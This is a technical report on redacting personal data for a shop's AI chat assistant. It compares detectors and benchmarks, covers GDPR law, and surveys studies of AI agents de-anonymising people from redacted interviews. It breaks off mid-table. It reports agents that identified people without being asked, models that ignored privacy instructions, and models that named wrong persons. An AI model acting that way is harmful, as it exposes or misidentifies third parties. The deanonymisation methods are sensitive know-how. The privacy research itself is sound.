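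Qwen also invented 106 placeholders across both languages that the software had never issued, while Gemma invented none. Most of the saved examples are [ORG_2], in replies that refer to an organisation not named in the document. The software has no value to substitute for an invented placeholder, so the placeholder stays in the letter.

Accepting altered placeholders is also risky. If the shop kept one list of pairs for all its customers, a [PERSON_7] invented by the model could be replaced with a stranger's name. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a stricter system, which restores a placeholder only if its identifier matches a stored entry and passes further checks. This stops made-up placeholders from releasing real data, but it leaves more letters with unresolved placeholders, because the system doesn't restore any that the model has rewritten.

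Substitutes fail less visibly than placeholders. A customer who receives "Dear [PERSON_2]" can tell something has gone wrong, but "Dear Peter Walsh" looks like a letter meant for somebody else. The model may also shorten the name to "Peter", which doesn't match the stored "Peter Walsh". SurrogateShield looks for full names first, then for parts of any names it hasn't found, and finally for near matches. It doesn't search for parts of names it has already restored, because a search for "Ashley" after restoring "Ashley Wise" would also change "Ashley County".

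Two people must also never share a substitute. Elmahallawy and colleagues tested an earlier system, Prεεmpt, which reused substitutes across different names 875 times and could restore only 72.9% of the names it had replaced. Their own system checks for such clashes and restored every name.

High restoration rates count only the substitutes that the model repeats in its answer. In tests with three small models, Elmahallawy and colleagues restored every substitute that appeared in an answer, but the models repeated only 42%, 49% and 80% of the substitutes they received. An answer that leaves out Priya's name may be good, or it may lack a detail the reader needed.

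### When the task needs the real value

Once a placeholder replaces a value, the model can't answer some questions about the value itself. If Priya asks whether the shop misspelled her surname as "Niar" on the parcel, the model receives two different placeholders and can't compare the spellings.

Dates are hard to replace because the intervals between them also carry meaning. Elmahallawy and colleagues tested this on 97 documents with two dates each. Encrypting each date separately preserved their order in 53.6% of cases, little better than chance, and the model calculated none of the dates correctly. Shifting both dates by the same number of days always preserved their order, and the model calculated 97.9% of dates correctly.

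However, the shifted dates no longer matched the real date of the conversation, so the model could rarely tell whether an event was past or future. Its score on this fell to 5.2%, from 73.2% on the unaltered text. Shifting the date given to the model as "today" by the same amount raised the score to 77.3%. If Priya's kettle arrived ten days ago, the assistant can then still work out that she is within the 14-day return period, even though every date it has is years off.

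Tools often need real values too. The order database has no record of [EMAIL_ADDRESS_1], so the shop's software has to put the address back into the look-up before running it, then redact the result before the model receives it. The software uses the same stored pairs for this redaction so that Priya keeps the same placeholder. Elmahallawy and colleagues leave tool calls out of their evaluation.

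### The list of pairs

Reversible replacement gives the shop something new to protect, its list of pairs. The list gathers the names, addresses and card numbers from customers' messages in one place, sorted and labelled, which would make it more convenient for a thief than the messages themselves.

SurrogateShield encrypts the pairs for each conversation under a separate key, so someone who steals one key can't decrypt the pairs from other conversations. Jathanna notes that this protects the data on a lost laptop, but not on a computer where malware can read the memory.

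Elmahallawy and colleagues store less by encrypting phone and card numbers into other numbers of the same format, which the software can decrypt with a key instead of looking them up. Each name must still be stored with its replacement, and the system deletes these pairs and the keys when the session ends. The shop could do the same, but if a customer came back the next day, the assistant could not restore the names in the earlier conversation.

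### Personal data in the answer

Personal data in the model's answer can come from several places. Priya may have typed it herself, or it may come from a record that the shop's software retrieved. A software fault may have mixed in data from another customer's session. The model may be reproducing data it memorised during training, which research has shown can happen. Or the model may have invented a plausible phone number.

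A filter that receives only the answer can't distinguish these cases, because the text is the same in both. "We'll deliver it to 14 Elm Road" is helpful if Priya lives there and a leak if a stranger does. Masking every address would prevent Priya from checking where her kettle is going, but allowing addresses would also let the stranger's through.

To do better, the filter needs information about who is asking. The shop could give it the logged-in customer's record and let it pass only values that appear there. This would catch most strangers' addresses, but it would also mask the address of a new neighbour Priya had just asked the shop to leave the parcel with. To avoid this, the shop would also have to allow details from the current conversation, which somebody impersonating a customer could exploit.

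It makes more sense for the filter to check the answer before the software restores the names, since a later check may remove them again. Before that step, the answer should contain only placeholders, so a real address is suspicious because it can't have come from a properly redacted message. If the shop uses realistic substitutes instead, the filter also has to look up each name to see whether the shop made it up.

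### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending text to the screen in small chunks as the model writes it. This can split a value between chunks. For example, one chunk might end with "priya.nair@exam" and the next begin with "ple.com". The email pattern matches neither piece, because the first has no dot and domain ending after the @ sign and the second has no @ sign. A filter that checked each chunk separately would let the whole address through.

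The filter therefore has to hold some text back until it has enough to check. The software that restores names has the same problem when a placeholder arrives in two pieces, such as "[PERSON" and then "_2]".

Kocoń and colleagues describe two modes for the PLLuM guard. Without streaming, the guard waits for the full answer, and if a check fails, it can have the model generate a corrected version and check that too. With streaming, it holds back each sentence until it is complete, then sends it on if it passes the check. At the first violation, the guard stops the answer and sends a refusal, because the user may already have read the earlier sentences and the guard can't take them back.

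The delay is small if the check is fast. Suppose the shop's model writes 50 tokens a second and each sentence has 20. The customer sees the first sentence after about 0.4 seconds, instead of waiting four seconds for a complete 200-token answer. The slowest filter that Yashwant and colleagues measured took a median of 38 milliseconds on texts longer than most sentences. The model can keep writing during each check, so the last sentence would arrive only about 0.04 seconds late. If each check were instead a one-second call to another language model, checking the ten sentences one after another would take ten seconds, longer than the four seconds needed to write them.

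False alarms are a bigger problem than the delay. The example filter in the first section flagged 995 harmless responses a day, and under the stopping rule the customer would see each of those responses break off and turn into a refusal. A filter that only masks personal data can avoid this by replacing the value in the sentence it is holding and then continuing.

Checking each sentence separately also misses values split across sentences. For example, "The street is Elm Road. The number is 14." reveals a full address, but neither sentence contains all of it.

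### Copies that bypass the filter

Yashwant and colleagues point out that prompts go to application logs and traces as well as to the model. Traces are step-by-step records that engineers use to debug and evaluate a system. Unless the shop redacts a customer's message before writing it to these logs and traces, they will contain the real values instead of placeholders, however good the filter is.

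Tracing can easily expose redacted values. *LLM Security & Guardrails*, a guide from the tracing-software company Langfuse, gives sample code that redacts a legal complaint, asks a model to summarise it, and restores the names. The code traces every step, including the outermost function, which receives the complaint before redaction. The guide says the resulting trace shows the plaintiff's name back in the response. This is useful for checking that the filter works, but a company that copied the design with real customers would send its tracing service the names it had hidden from the model's provider.

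Retrieved documents need the same care. SurrogateShield replaces the personal data in a user's documents before adding them to its search index. It keeps each real value and its replacement in one list shared by all conversations, so that it can restore names when an answer cites a document. This is reasonable on a single person's computer. But if the shop indexed its old case notes this way, an answer to one customer could cite another customer's case, and the software would restore that other customer's real name.

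## How accurate the detectors are

Redaction protects only the values that a filter finds. In published tests, the filter Presidio has found from about a fifth to all of the values of a given kind. Much of the spread is because the tests used different texts and counting rules.

### Four filters on 100 CVs

Yashwant and colleagues compared four filters on 100 synthetic CVs for warehouse jobs. Each CV contained nine values to remove: the applicant's first name, last name, email address, phone number, street address, ZIP code and date of birth, plus a referee's name and phone number. It also contained six business terms to keep, such as the applicant's skills and employer.

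All four filters searched for the applicant's name, which the system already had on file. One relied on patterns for everything else. The other three also used spaCy's trained recogniser to find names. One of these used spaCy directly, one used it through Presidio limited to names, and one used it through Presidio with several recognisers switched on.

| Filter | Values caught, of 900 | Median time per CV | Start-up time |
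|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 800 (88.9%) | 0.20 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Presidio | 900 (100%) | 37.59 ms | 5,021 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 900 (100%) | 30.23 ms | 1,417 ms |
| spaCy for names, patterns for the rest | 900 (100%) | 13.48 ms | 1,699 ms |

The pattern filter missed all 100 referees' names and nothing else. Every filter kept all 600 business terms.

Even Presidio would add only 0.41% to the 9,120 ms that a typical call to the language model took, so speed is a poor reason to leave names unprotected. It matters more for bulk jobs, such as cleaning a shop's old case notes, where the fastest of the three spaCy filters gets through about 74 documents a second and Presidio about 27. Start-up time matters only if the software starts afresh for many requests. (Presidio also ran before the other two, which could then reuse files already in memory, so the start-up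 times aren't a fair comparison.)

Detectors also slow down when many requests arrive together. Minko and colleagues found that GLiNER Guard took about 0.02 seconds to process a single request, but a median of 0.48 seconds when one graphics processor was handling 194 requests a second. The shop produces 100,000 responses a day, an average of just over one a second, so it would rarely have this problem.

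### Why the CV test was easy

The perfect scores are a poor guide to how the filters would do on real messages. The CVs averaged only 523 characters and all had the same layout. The filters already had the applicants' names, so the only values that strictly needed a trained recogniser were the referees' names, which the researchers drew from a list of just five. Finding five names about 20 times each is much weaker evidence than finding 100 different names.

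The pattern filter benefited too. The same team wrote the patterns and the program that generated the CVs, so phone numbers and dates came in formats the patterns could match, but real applicants don't always use those formats.

The filters hid no business terms, but that result depends on a hand-made list that stops them from treating words such as "jack" as names. The researchers fitted the list to this kind of CV and tested the filters on the same kind, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary words spaCy would hide in customers' complaints about kettles.

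The scoring was also generous, because a value counted as leaked only if all of it remained in the text. If a filter hid the "4521" in "4521 Maple Ave" but left the street name, the address would count as caught.

Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and expect all four designs to miss some values in real text. Presidio's results on SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations, support this. Minko and colleagues report that Presidio caught 79% of names in the legal questions and 80% in the medical consultations. It caught about two-thirds of phone numbers, 34% to 39% of identity numbers and about a fifth of web addresses. In that test it had neither a list of known people nor the extra patterns that the ManpowerGroup team had added.

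### Privacy Filter's own results

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset in six languages. Token-level precision was 0.940 and recall was 0.980, for an F1 score of 0.960. OpenAI says it did not train the filter on any of this dataset.

Many of the filter's apparent mistakes were labeling errors in the dataset. OpenAI had GPT-5.4, one of its larger models, review the items that Privacy Filter had marked but that were not labeled in the dataset. GPT-5.4 judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal data, and human reviewers agreed in all 100 cases they checked. Leaving these items out raised F1 to 0.974. The corrected score may still be slightly too high, because the review did not cover names that were missing from both the filter's output and the dataset's labels.

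On SPY, Privacy Filter's F1 was only 0.545, with precision of 0.414 and recall of 0.795. Precision was low partly because SPY labels only the details of the person asking the question, so correctly finding somebody else's name counts as a false alarm. The recall is more worrying, because the filter missed about a fifth of the tokens it should have found. OpenAI attributes this to unusual kinds of account number.

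Further training on only 1% of SPY's training data raised F1 to 0.879, and training on 10% raised it to 0.962. But in learning to detect SPY's account numbers, the filter presumably also learned to leave other people's names in the text, as SPY does. A shop that wants to redact the name of a neighbour who took in a parcel would need training data that labels such names.

In OpenAI's tests on short English sentences, overall recall was 0.863 when a clue such as "my phone number is" came just before the value, 0.705 when it came just after, and 0.584 without one. The averages hide large differences between kinds of data:

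| Kind of data | Recall with a clue before it | Recall with no clue |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.885 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.220 |
| Password or other secret | 0.708 | 0.361 |
| Street address | 0.414 | 0.214 |

An email address is recognisable from its format alone. Recall was poor for street addresses even with a clue, which matters to a shop that routinely handles home addresses. OpenAI designed the test sentences to find the filter's limits, so recall on ordinary messages could well be higher.

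**Other languages.** Recall on PII-Masking-300k varied little between languages, from 0.937 in Dutch to 0.969 in French. OpenAI also wrote synthetic tests in 13 languages that the dataset doesn't cover, and recall on those tests ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese.

The gap was wider when OpenAI tested sentences with a clue before the value. Recall was 0.956 in English, but between 0.715 (Turkish) and 0.821 (Korean) in the 11 other languages. However, OpenAI reports 0.863 elsewhere for what seem to be the same 1,181 English sentences and doesn't explain the difference, so Turkish is either 24 or 15 percentage points behind English. Unusual formatting can also lower recall.

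### RedactionBench

In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 200 documents, including tax forms, medical records, emails and server logs. They based 101 on real documents and wrote the rest with the help of language models. The median document has 108 labelled items, compared with three to seven in the three synthetic datasets that developers use most often.

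The researchers, from the network-security company A10 Networks, sorted the items into two groups. Mandatory items, such as passwords, are unsafe to share in any setting. Contextual items are sensitive only in some settings. In a vehicle record, for example, the number plate is mandatory and "2015 Nissan Rogue" is contextual.

Their measure, the R-Score, gives credit for hiding mandatory items and takes no side on contextual ones, as long as the filter hides each of them completely or leaves it alone. The formula is:

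R-Score = Σm / (M + Σ(1 − c) + Σf)

M is the number of mandatory items, and m is the share of each one that the filter hid. For each contextual item that the filter touched, c is the share it hid, so hiding half of one adds a penalty of 0.5. Each stretch of harmless text that the filter hid adds a penalty f of 1, or 2 if it fills a whole gap of at least three characters between labelled items. (If a document has no mandatory items, hiding contextual ones earns credit instead, since there would otherwise be nothing to score.)

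Suppose that Priya Nair's name, card number and email address are mandatory and her order number is contextual. A filter hides the card number, the email address, her first name but not her last, and half of the order number. It also hides the harmless word "arrived". The top of the fraction is 1 for the card number, 1 for the email address and 0.5 for the name, which makes 2.5. The bottom is 3 for the mandatory items, 0.5 for the half-hidden order number and 1 for "arrived", which makes 4.5, so the score is 2.5 / 4.5 = 0.56. If the filter had hidden all or none of the order number, the score would have been 2.5 / 4 = 0.63.

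Privacy Filter scored 0.58, the best result for a small detector. The next best, a GLiNER model, scored 0.47, even though the researchers had set the GLiNER models' thresholds using the test documents. GLiNER Guard's two compact versions scored 0.24 and 0.22. Claude Opus 4.6, a large general-purpose model from Anthropic, had the highest score overall, 0.71. The researchers asked the large models to edit each document with a file-editing tool, which worked better than asking for the redactions in a written answer.

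Scores varied widely between kinds of document:

| Kind of document | Privacy Filter | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Emails | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Financial | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Government | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Source code | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Records of typed commands | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Logs | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| All 200 documents | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The low scores on logs are another reason to redact messages before logging them, instead of cleaning the logs afterwards.

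Hiding harmless text lowers the score, as does missing personal data, so a score of 0.71 does not mean that the model found 71% of the personal data. The comparison between small and large models is also not entirely even, because the researchers used language models to draft labels for some documents with hundreds of items before people reviewed them. This could favour systems that make similar choices, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 0.13.

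### What 85 people chose to hide

Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people to redact parts of 56 of the documents. The participants lived in the United States, had at least a bachelor's degree and received no list of what counted as personal data. They hid 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the contextual items, and they left 94.1% of the harmless stretches alone.

Some people hid nearly all the contextual items and others hid hardly any, so the average near 50% seems to reflect different policies rather than guessing. Two people who saw the same contextual item disagreed about it 33% of the time, compared with 18% for mandatory items and 10% for harmless text. No filter can satisfy both groups, which supports the decision to keep contextual items from deciding the score.

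The percentages are approximate because many participants started with text that the researchers had already partly redacted, sometimes incorrectly. Those who started with better redactions tended to finish with better ones. To compare people with models, the researchers used only the text that started with no redactions and took the majority's decision on each character. On 48 documents, this combined human answer scored 0.77, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.4, 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.64 for Privacy Filter.

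The large models therefore did about as well as a group of careful amateurs who had to guess the test's rules. How they compare with a trained records officer is still unknown. Qwen 3.5 scored 0.80, and the shop could run it on its own servers to keep customers' messages in-house. But it has 397 billion weights, so it needs much more expensive hardware than Privacy Filter.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

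It would be a mistake to put all these numbers in one league table, because they don't measure the same thing:

| Detector | Test | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio with added rules | Synthetic CVs | Recall | 1.00 |
| Presidio | SPY, identity numbers in legal questions | Recall | 0.34 |
| Privacy Filter | PII-Masking-300k | F1 by token | 0.96 |
| Privacy Filter | SPY | F1 by token | 0.55 |
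| Privacy Filter | RedactionBench | R-Score | 0.58 |
| GLiNER Guard with added rules | Russian customer messages and chats | F1 by exact span | 0.84 |
| GLiNER Guard alone | RedactionBench | R-Score | 0.24 |

The tests differ in what they expect a filter to redact. Yashwant and colleagues wanted the applicant's city to stay readable, because an employer needs it and it doesn't identify anyone by itself. When OpenAI scored Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, it counted cities as part of a private address, so leaving "Memphis" in the text would be an error there but correct in the test by Yashwant and colleagues.

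The matching rules also differ. Suppose a filter hides "Nair" but leaves "Priya". If each word is one token, the filter has caught half the name when scored by token. When scored by exact span, it has missed the name and raised a false alarm, because the span it marked doesn't match the answer key. It gets half credit under the R-Score. In the CV test, an applicant's first and last names were separate values, so this would count as one catch and one leak. A referee's name was a single value, so hiding only the surname would count as a full catch.

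The rules for what counts as a match can change scores a lot. Privacy Filter's F1 on PII-Masking-300k drops from 0.960 to 0.926 when only exact spans count. On passwords and keys in source code, the same rule lowers its F1 from 0.842 to 0.617, because the filter often finds part of a key but misjudges where it starts or ends.

A filter can also find the right text and give it the wrong label. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) scored the same outputs with and without a check on labels. Recall for one version of Mixtral, an open language model, was 0.834 when any label was accepted and 0.553 when the label had to be right. The lower figure matters when software relies on the labels, for example to identify which placeholder stands for an email address so it can look up a customer, but not when the filter replaces everything it finds with [REDACTED].

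Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. In RedactionBench, three of the four large general-purpose models beat every small detector, and the fourth came just behind Privacy Filter. Garza and colleagues used short synthetic texts, on which BERT-NER, a small conventional recogniser, had a recall of 0.982 and GPT-4, with worked examples in its prompt, had 0.900. Learning a dataset's conventions probably helps a model on short synthetic texts, while a wider understanding of the text helps on long documents. GPT-4 is also much older than the models in RedactionBench. Some numbers in the *PRvL* paper don't match its own tables, so small differences between its models are best ignored.

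Software around models can also reverse their ranking. On the names in Minko and colleagues' Russian test, the larger version of GLiNER Guard scored an F1 of 83.1 out of 100 by itself, and a compact version scored 74.6. After the team's software merged spans and converted labels, the larger version fell to 52.3 and the compact one rose to 75.7. Rules found every email address, but scored only 60.4 on phone numbers and 49.6 on passport numbers.

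To choose between two filters, the shop has to run both on the same sample of its own messages and score them by the same rule. The sample has to be fairly large. If a filter catches 490 of 500 labelled values, its measured recall is 98%, plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error is wider if the same few names recur.

### How often a document leaks

Recall is measured per value, but a customer cares whether any personal data in her message got past the filter. Suppose a filter catches each value independently with a probability of 0.98. The chance that it catches all nine values in a CV is 0.98⁹, or about 0.834, so about 17% of such CVs would leak at least one value.

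Longer documents leak more often because they tend to contain more private values. A message with three values, like Priya's, would leak at least one 6% of the time. The European court documents in the *Redakto* tests contained 86 private items on average, and 82% of documents with that many would leak something. To keep leaks below 1% of nine-value CVs, the filter would need to catch 99.89% of values.

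In practice, misses aren't independent. The pattern filter in the CV test caught 88.9% of values but didn't fully redact any of the CVs, because it missed the referee's name in every one. If its misses had been independent, about 35% of the CVs would have been fully redacted.

Misses can also cluster in a few documents. A filter that misses 2% of values leaks 18 values in every 100 nine-value CVs. Those 18 could be spread across 18 CVs, or they could be every value in just two, perhaps because the filter handles the language of those CVs badly. The 17% figure, which assumes that misses are independent, is therefore close to the worst case for the number of documents that leak, but it doesn't measure how much each one reveals.

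Clustered errors also put some people at more risk than others. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming customs. A customer whose surname the filter doesn't recognise may have it exposed in every message she writes, while most customers never have a problem. An average recall of 98% would hide this, so recall is worth measuring separately for different languages and kinds of name.

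Correlated misses also limit the value of a second filter. Two filters that each miss 2% of values will together miss only 0.04% if their misses are independent, but still 2% if they miss the same values, such as certain surnames. Two recognisers trained on similar text are more likely to share misses than a recogniser and a search for the customer's known name are.

### The cost of hiding too much

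Over-redaction, which means hiding harmless text, is also an error, but some tests barely measure it. The CV test checked only six chosen terms in each document, so a filter could have hidden other useful words without lowering its score.

On source code, Privacy Filter caught 96.5% of the tokens in real passwords and keys, but about a quarter of the tokens it marked were not part of one. Those false alarms may be acceptable in a tool that searches code for leaked passwords, since a programmer can check each one, but they are less acceptable when software deletes the text automatically. OpenAI warns that in medical, legal and financial work, excess redaction can remove facts people need to make decisions.

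Language models that rewrite the whole text can add placeholders for names that the original did not contain. In an example from Garza and colleagues, a model rewrote "Thank you for your interest." with a name placeholder at the end.

The choice of measure decides how much these errors count. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. OpenAI also used F2, which gives recall more weight, when it tuned Privacy Filter's decoder:

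F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

On SPY before the extra training, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.545 and an F2 of 0.67, both calculated from the same precision and recall. F2 gives more weight to recall, so it suits an organisation that would much rather redact a harmless word than leak a name.

The shop might reasonably set the filter to hide more in a log than in a live chat. If the filter hides an order number in the chat, the assistant has to ask for it again, and the filter will probably hide it again. If engineers use the log only to count errors, a missing order number hardly matters.

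## Personal information that no list of entities covers

A filter can remove every name and number from a message and still leave its writer easy to identify. Suppose the shop's filter turns one complaint into this:

> Hi, [PERSON_1] here. I'm the head teacher in Calderwick, and my kettle came the week the storm took the school roof off, so nobody was there to sign for it. Please ring [PHONE_NUMBER_1].

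Readers could probably still identify the head teacher, even though both placeholders are correct and the filter would score perfectly on a test that counts names and numbers. A village usually has one head teacher, and the local paper would report a storm that took off a school roof, probably with a quote from her. Hiding "Calderwick" as well would help only a little. Few schools lose a roof in any one year, so someone could probably find the village by searching for the storm.

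### Quasi-identifiers

Thousands of people are head teachers, and hundreds of people may live in Calderwick. Researchers call details such as occupation and place of residence quasi-identifiers because they can single someone out when combined, even if none of them does so alone.

The best-known demonstration used medical records. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars (*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, 2000). The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Many American states were sharing hospital data that had no names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files could match names to hospital records. The first person Sweeney identified this way was William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, according to *How unique am I?*, a page from her own project, AboutMyInfo.

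Matching works because there are far more combinations of ZIP code, birth date and sex than there are people. Cambridge had 54,805 voters but 365,000 possible combinations (5 ZIP codes × 36,500 birth dates in a century × 2 sexes). From the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that these three fields were enough to single out 87% of the US population. The estimate fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county.

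People still quote the 87% figure, including Jathanna, but it is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle counted the people of each sex and age in each ZIP code and assumed that birthdays fall evenly through the year. If a group has n people, the chance that one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is:

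(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

For a group of 200, which is typical for Americans under 50, this gives 58%.

Golle was not sure what caused the gap between his figure and Sweeney's, but he suspected the 1990 data, because the full census tables could not be searched by ZIP code. Another reason may be that Sweeney's figure was an upper bound, and AboutMyInfo now gives it as "at most 87 percent". For example, 200 people could all have different birthdays, but Golle's formula predicts that only about 116 of them would have a birthday no one else in the group shares.

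Making a detail less precise can protect people without removing the detail. When Golle replaced the full birth date with the year of birth, the share of people who were unique fell from 63% to 0.2%. A filter could do the same, but only for combinations that somebody has listed. Jathanna's SurrogateShield checks for ten combinations, including ZIP code with birth date and gender, and warns the user before it sends a message containing one. Such a list can work for a database, which has a fixed set of columns, but customers can write about anything, including details nobody would think to list, such as a missing school roof.

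### What ordinary remarks give away

Messages also reveal facts that their writers don't state. Suppose a customer asks for a lighter kettle because her new tablets make her hands shake, and says she needs it before her grandson's graduation. A reader can guess her approximate age and that she has a medical condition, but the message contains no age or diagnosis for a filter to mark.

Language models can make such guesses too. Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can infer a writer's location, age and income from text that looks harmless (cited in *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026). A careful person could often do the same, but not for 100,000 messages a day. Some of the guesses will be wrong, but a customer can still be harmed if somebody acts on a mistaken belief about her health.

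Models can also identify people by combining clues that reveal little on their own. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested this on the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings published without names. In the test with the fewest clues per person, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a conventional matching program. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to a person without being asked. An assistant that can search the web might therefore identify a customer during an unrelated task.

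### Agents that search the web

Identifying somebody from a long text used to take hours of skilled work, which protected most people. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI in their jobs, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A model with web search linked six of those interviews to specific publications. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

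Li reported the problem to Anthropic within a day of the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) judged that their agent had identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection. It named two more, but the transcripts contradicted those matches. The researchers also tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. With the links and other direct identifiers removed, the agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly. These users had not tried to hide, so the researchers expect most anonymous accounts to be harder to identify.

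The results for scientists cover only those who discussed their past research, so they are a poor guide to the whole collection. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Even those matches are not certain, because the collection has no list of real names to check them against.

Wen and Li built a test with known answers by generating 822 synthetic interviews from public web pages about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then told models in 15 configurations to identify each person. The best five configurations correctly identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

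The models' confidence ratings made it easy to pick out the correct answers. For the six strongest configurations with web search, between 89% and 97% of the names given with high confidence were right. Someone with many transcripts could keep only the high-confidence names and have a fairly reliable list.

Everyone in this test had a public web page, so the success rates would be lower for the shop's customers in general. Most people who write about a late kettle reveal little else. The head teacher is more like the people in the test, because her message mentions an event that other websites describe.

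**Redaction against these agents.** Wen and Li then used Presidio to redact 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had already identified the person. Redaction lowered the 12 configurations' average accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The model Kimi K3 reached 85.3% by itself, so an attacker would not need all 12.

The interviews no longer contained personal names, so Presidio had relatively little left to find and changed only 0.42% of the characters. The result therefore doesn't measure how much the first round of redaction had helped, but it suggests that most of the remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role alongside a project and a length of time.

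Telling the models to protect privacy worked better on average, lowering accuracy to 21.6%, but some models did not follow the instruction. When a model withheld the name, it still described the person in 58% of cases, with details such as occupation and employer. One answer gave a researcher's field, two institutions and an unusual job title. A filter searching this answer for names would find none, but a reader could probably identify the researcher with one search.

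Mistakes can also harm people who have nothing to do with the text. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

### What EU law counts as personal data

The definition of personal data given at the start comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It includes information about people who can be identified only indirectly, so it is broader than an engineer's list of entities. Under the regulation, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and time involved. The head teacher's message would very probably still be personal data after redaction. A four-minute search that costs less than fifty cents is much easier to call "reasonably likely" than a week of detective work.

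The GDPR treats data as pseudonymised if nobody can link it to a person without extra information that is kept separately. The shop's numbered placeholders are meant to work this way, with the list of pairs as the extra information. Pseudonymised data is still personal data for the shop because the shop has the list.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered whether coded data is also personal data for a company that receives it without the list matching codes to names. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify the people. But the agency's duty to tell the shareholders and creditors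 who would receive their data did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them.

Replacing names therefore does not remove the shop's own obligations. The company that runs the model might be able to treat some of the messages as anonymous, but probably not the head teacher's. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, based on whether each holder of the data can identify the person.

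### Testing what a reader can still work out

RedacBench, a benchmark by Jeon and colleagues, tests whether a reader can still infer facts from a redacted text, whereas most tests of redaction check whether a filter hid the right characters. It contains 514 texts: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 government emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, and 36 student essays. With help from a language model, two annotators divided the content into 8,053 propositions, each a single fact that the text states or implies. For example, if someone writes about attending a meeting at a company, one proposition might be that the writer works there.

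The benchmark also has 187 policies that describe what to keep confidential, from instructors' names to business strategy. A proposition is sensitive if revealing it would break the policy. After a system redacts a text, GPT-4.1-mini checks which propositions a reader could still infer. The security score is the share of sensitive propositions that a reader can no longer infer, and the utility score is the share of the other propositions that a reader still can.

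In one of the emails, an Enron employee asks for help with financing a 134-unit apartment complex in San Marcos. A filter could mask the number and the town, but the reader would still know that he wants a loan to build apartments. If the policy protects investment plans, masking those two details isn't enough.

Jeon and colleagues compared masking individual words with having a model rewrite the text, once or twice. Each cell below gives the scores, in percent, after masking, after one rewrite and after two rewrites, in that order:

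| Model | Security score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.9 / 72.3 / 77.1 | 80.2 / 48.7 / 45.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 / 63.4 / 80.9 | 75.8 / 57.2 / 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 / 59.5 / 68.5 | 78.3 / 68.6 / 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6 / 63.5 / 75.8 | 72.8 / 59.1 / 44.4 |

Masking removed at most 51.6% of the sensitive facts with any of the 11 models tested. The best security result was 80.9%, from two rewrites by GPT-5-mini, but these also lost more than three-fifths of the facts that should have stayed. The checking model missed 1.45% of facts that were present and reported 2.62% that were not, but these errors are small compared with the differences in the table.

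Some of the loss is unavoidable because facts overlap. For example, it is hard to hide that the Enron employee is planning a building project while still saying that he expects to buy the land in January.

A rewritten text can also look more complete than it is. With GPT-4.1, the utility score was 82.0% after masking and 55.1% after one rewrite, but a separate rating of overall similarity to the original rose slightly, from 77.5 to 80.2. Rewriting can add errors too. In one check of GPT-4.1's rewrites, 3.36% of the facts had no support in the original.

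Live conversation makes the task harder. When GPT-4.1-nano received each text in short pieces instead of all at once, its security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2%. A later remark can make an earlier one sensitive after the model has already let it through. The model's utility score rose from 52.6% to 60.9%, so it was probably removing less text overall, sensitive or not.

### Redaction or rewriting

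Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, made a similar comparison with web-searching agents as the test. They used 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or a small group. They treated each interview in several ways, then had three models try to identify the person again:

| Treatment | Interviews still identified, of 53 | Useful information kept |
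|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
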